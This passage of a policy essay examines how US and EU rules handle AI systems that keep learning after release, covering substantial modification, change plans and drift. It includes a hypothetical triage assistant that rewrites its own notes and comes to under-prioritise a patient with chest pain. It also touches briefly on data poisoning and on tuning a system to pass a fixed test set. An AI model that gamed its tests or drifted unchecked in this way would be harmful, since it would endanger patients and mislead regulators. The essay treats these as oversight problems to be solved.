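On 25 June 2026, the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it describes as the first medical software with a patient-facing language model, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026). Clearance for a model to talk to patients does not by itself permit it to learn from them.

A locked device can still lose accuracy over time. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture this because a gradual decline isn't a reportable event.

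### The EU's rules on systems that continue to learn

The AI Act's main safety requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment tools and many medical devices. They don't normally apply to music recommenders or ordinary chatbots. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider (usually the company that developed it) must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against these requirements.

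If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15 requires the provider to design it to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers must also protect all high-risk systems against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, where appropriate with measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article sets no numerical limit for either risk, such as a share of poisoned data that a system must withstand.

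Under paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 43*, an online copy of that part of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The definition in Article 3(23) has two parts:

substantial modification = a change not planned in the initial assessment + an effect on compliance or on the intended purpose

A learning system can therefore change without a new assessment if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives the same exception and describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

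Khan and Saeed (2026) point out in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description of changes must be. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE. In one of CERRE's unclear cases, an employer regularly retrains a recruitment tool on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy across demographic groups. Whether the retraining requires a new assessment may depend on what the vendor anticipated in the first one, so vendors have a reason to describe future changes broadly.

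Khan and Saeed propose a strict reading for medical AI until official standards settle the matter. They would treat retraining as substantial if it alters any clinically relevant performance figure in the technical documentation, which, read literally, would include improving one.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law came into force six days earlier. According to the law firm VdA, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Medical devices have the later date. Under Article 111, systems already on sale generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A learning system could cross that threshold too without anyone noticing.

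Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate obligations. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should update their safety report when a change materially undermines the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. The code's examples include further training and access to new tools. A developer that makes such a change deliberately should finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change. This is hard to do with drift, because users already have the changed model by the time the developer notices.

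### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZwillGen, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws apply to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

California's law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The developer does not need anyone's approval to release the update. The report includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with biological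 weapons. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the same kinds of release require a report in New York.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a modification is substantial enough to report, but it doesn't define "substantially modified". New York's law has the same requirement, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Developers therefore choose their own threshold, though outsiders can read it and object.

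California counts repeated training toward the total that determines whether its law covers a model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit of 10²⁶, and then uses another 10²³ a day to train it on users' reactions. After ten days the total reaches the limit, and any further training makes the model a frontier model. But the law has no similar rule for adding up changes in a model's behaviour to determine when a report is due.

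### Does hourly retraining or a growing memory count?

Under these texts, whether an update is substantial depends on its effect, not on how often the system is updated. This is harder to judge for a long series of updates that are each too small to matter.

The FDA compares a modified device with the original, so it should detect small changes that add up to a large one. EU law probably has a similar effect, because CERRE treats the initial conformity assessment as the reference point for later changes, but no official guidance yet confirms how to add up small ones. In California and New York, a developer might never have to file a report if its published method compared each version only with the previous one, even if the model became very different over a year.

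The law is even less clear about growing memory, because the rules mostly predate agents that write their own notes. The FDA's guidance discusses changes to "the AI model", and notes don't change the model's weights. But the underlying US test is whether a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and a note can do that. The EU rules cover whole AI systems, and Recital 128's description of learning fits an agent that works differently because of its notes. On the most natural reading, then, new memory can count as a change under both US and EU rules.

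A change to a system's memory probably doesn't count under the state laws, which concern modified versions of a model. That isn't certain in California, because SB 53 defines an AI model broadly as an "engineered or machine-based system", and someone could argue that the system includes its memory.

### A triage assistant that rewrites its notes every night

A hypothetical assistant in a hospital emergency department reads a nurse's description of each new patient and suggests how urgently a doctor should see them. A company built it on another developer's language model, whose weights stay fixed. Every night the assistant reviews the day's cases and the nurses' corrections, then rewrites its own notes.

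After several busy shifts in which young adults with chest pain turned out to be well, the system writes, "Young adults with chest pain can usually wait." The next evening it gives a low priority to a 28-year-old with a blood clot in the lung.

| Question | What the texts settle | What is open to interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Does the FDA regulate it? | Not if it meets several criteria, including that professionals can independently review the basis for its advice | Whether a nurse can really do so when the advice depends on hundreds of notes |
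| Can the notes change without a new FDA submission? | Yes, if an authorised plan covers the change and the maker follows it | Whether the FDA would accept a plan for free-text notes |
| Is it high-risk in the EU? | The Act's high-risk list includes emergency patient triage | Whether an assistant that only advises nurses influences decisions enough to count |
| Does each night's rewrite need a new EU assessment? | No, if the provider determined the changes in advance and assessed them | How precisely the provider must describe notes that don't exist yet |
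| Do the state frontier laws apply to its maker? | No, if it only builds on another company's model | Little, unless the maker trains the model heavily itself |

The starting date in the EU is also uncertain. The rules would apply to the assistant from December 2027 as an emergency triage system, or from August 2028 as a medical device. If it is both, the earlier date presumably applies.

A note recording one patient's allergy is ordinary medical data, and treating it as a change to the device would be strange. The note about chest pain is different because it changes how the assistant ranks future patients. This distinction isn't in the texts, but a maker would need something like it to avoid treating every new record as an update.

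To get a change plan authorised, the maker could propose that software test each night's notes on a sealed set of past cases. If the assistant ranked too many emergencies as non-urgent compared with the original version, the hospital would keep the previous notes. The plan could also forbid any note that lowers the priority of chest pain. The FDA asks makers how they will avoid bias when they reuse test data. This is a serious problem here because the assistant would be tested on the same cases every night. If the maker kept adjusting the assistant until it passed, the notes could come to suit those cases without helping new patients. The FDA also asks how makers will protect against malicious data and, where relevant, how they will return to an earlier version.

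In the EU, Article 15 would require the provider to address a feedback loop. Patients who get a low priority wait longer, and some go home before a doctor examines them. The hospital's records then contain fewer confirmed emergencies among these patients, which seems to support the note. The provider would also have to consider that the assistant might copy a false statement from a referral letter into its notes. Article 15 describes data poisoning as manipulation of training data, so whether notes qualify is debatable, but the broader duty to resist outsiders who exploit weaknesses would probably cover them.

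Khan and Saeed consider a related case in which a triage tool's rankings shift because the developer of the underlying model retrains it, although the tool's maker has changed nothing. They read this as a substantial modification and say the maker should be able to return to the last validated version while it arranges a new assessment. By the same reasoning, our chest-pain note would be a substantial modification unless the original assessment had covered it. The maker can't complete a conformity assessment every day, so it would have to plan for such notes or stop them from taking effect automatically.

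An authorised change to one system can also make another system in the hospital work less well. In one of CERRE's examples, a vendor follows a plan declared in advance to improve software that estimates patients' risk before surgery. A separate ward alarm sets its thresholds from those estimates and was validated on the old ones, so it may work less well even though nobody has changed it. Changing a triage assistant whose rankings also guided bed allocation would create the same problem, and it isn't clear which company would be responsible.

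### Can a plan cover lessons that nobody expects?

Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, object that change plans written in advance cover only changes the maker can anticipate. A system that learns from users is useful partly because they teach it things its maker didn't know. If the maker could list those things beforehand, it could build them in before release. Freyer and colleagues welcome a proposal to add change plans to EU device law, but they think it leaves open-ended learning unresolved. Legislators may adopt the proposal in 2027 or 2028.

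The FDA's guidance suggests that a maker must describe the range within which a device may change, the tests it must pass and what happens if it fails, but doesn't have to predict everything the device will learn. A change outside that range needs a new review, as with the monitor that learned to predict instability. On this view, the limit on unexpected learning is deliberate, because the FDA can't judge the safety of a change that nobody has described.

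This reply is convincing when the thing that changes is a number, such as an alarm threshold, because the maker can limit it to a range and test both ends. It is much less convincing for notes in ordinary English. One sentence can affect patients whom no test case resembles, and in the memory experiments described earlier, agents applied notes far outside the situations that produced them. It would be safer to let the triage assistant draft notes every night but have clinicians review and test them in batches before they affect patients.

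That would give up some of the speed of continuous learning, but most makers already give up more. Freyer and colleagues report that the cost of reassessment often leads makers to sell a model that doesn't change, even though its accuracy may decline as patients and medical practice change.
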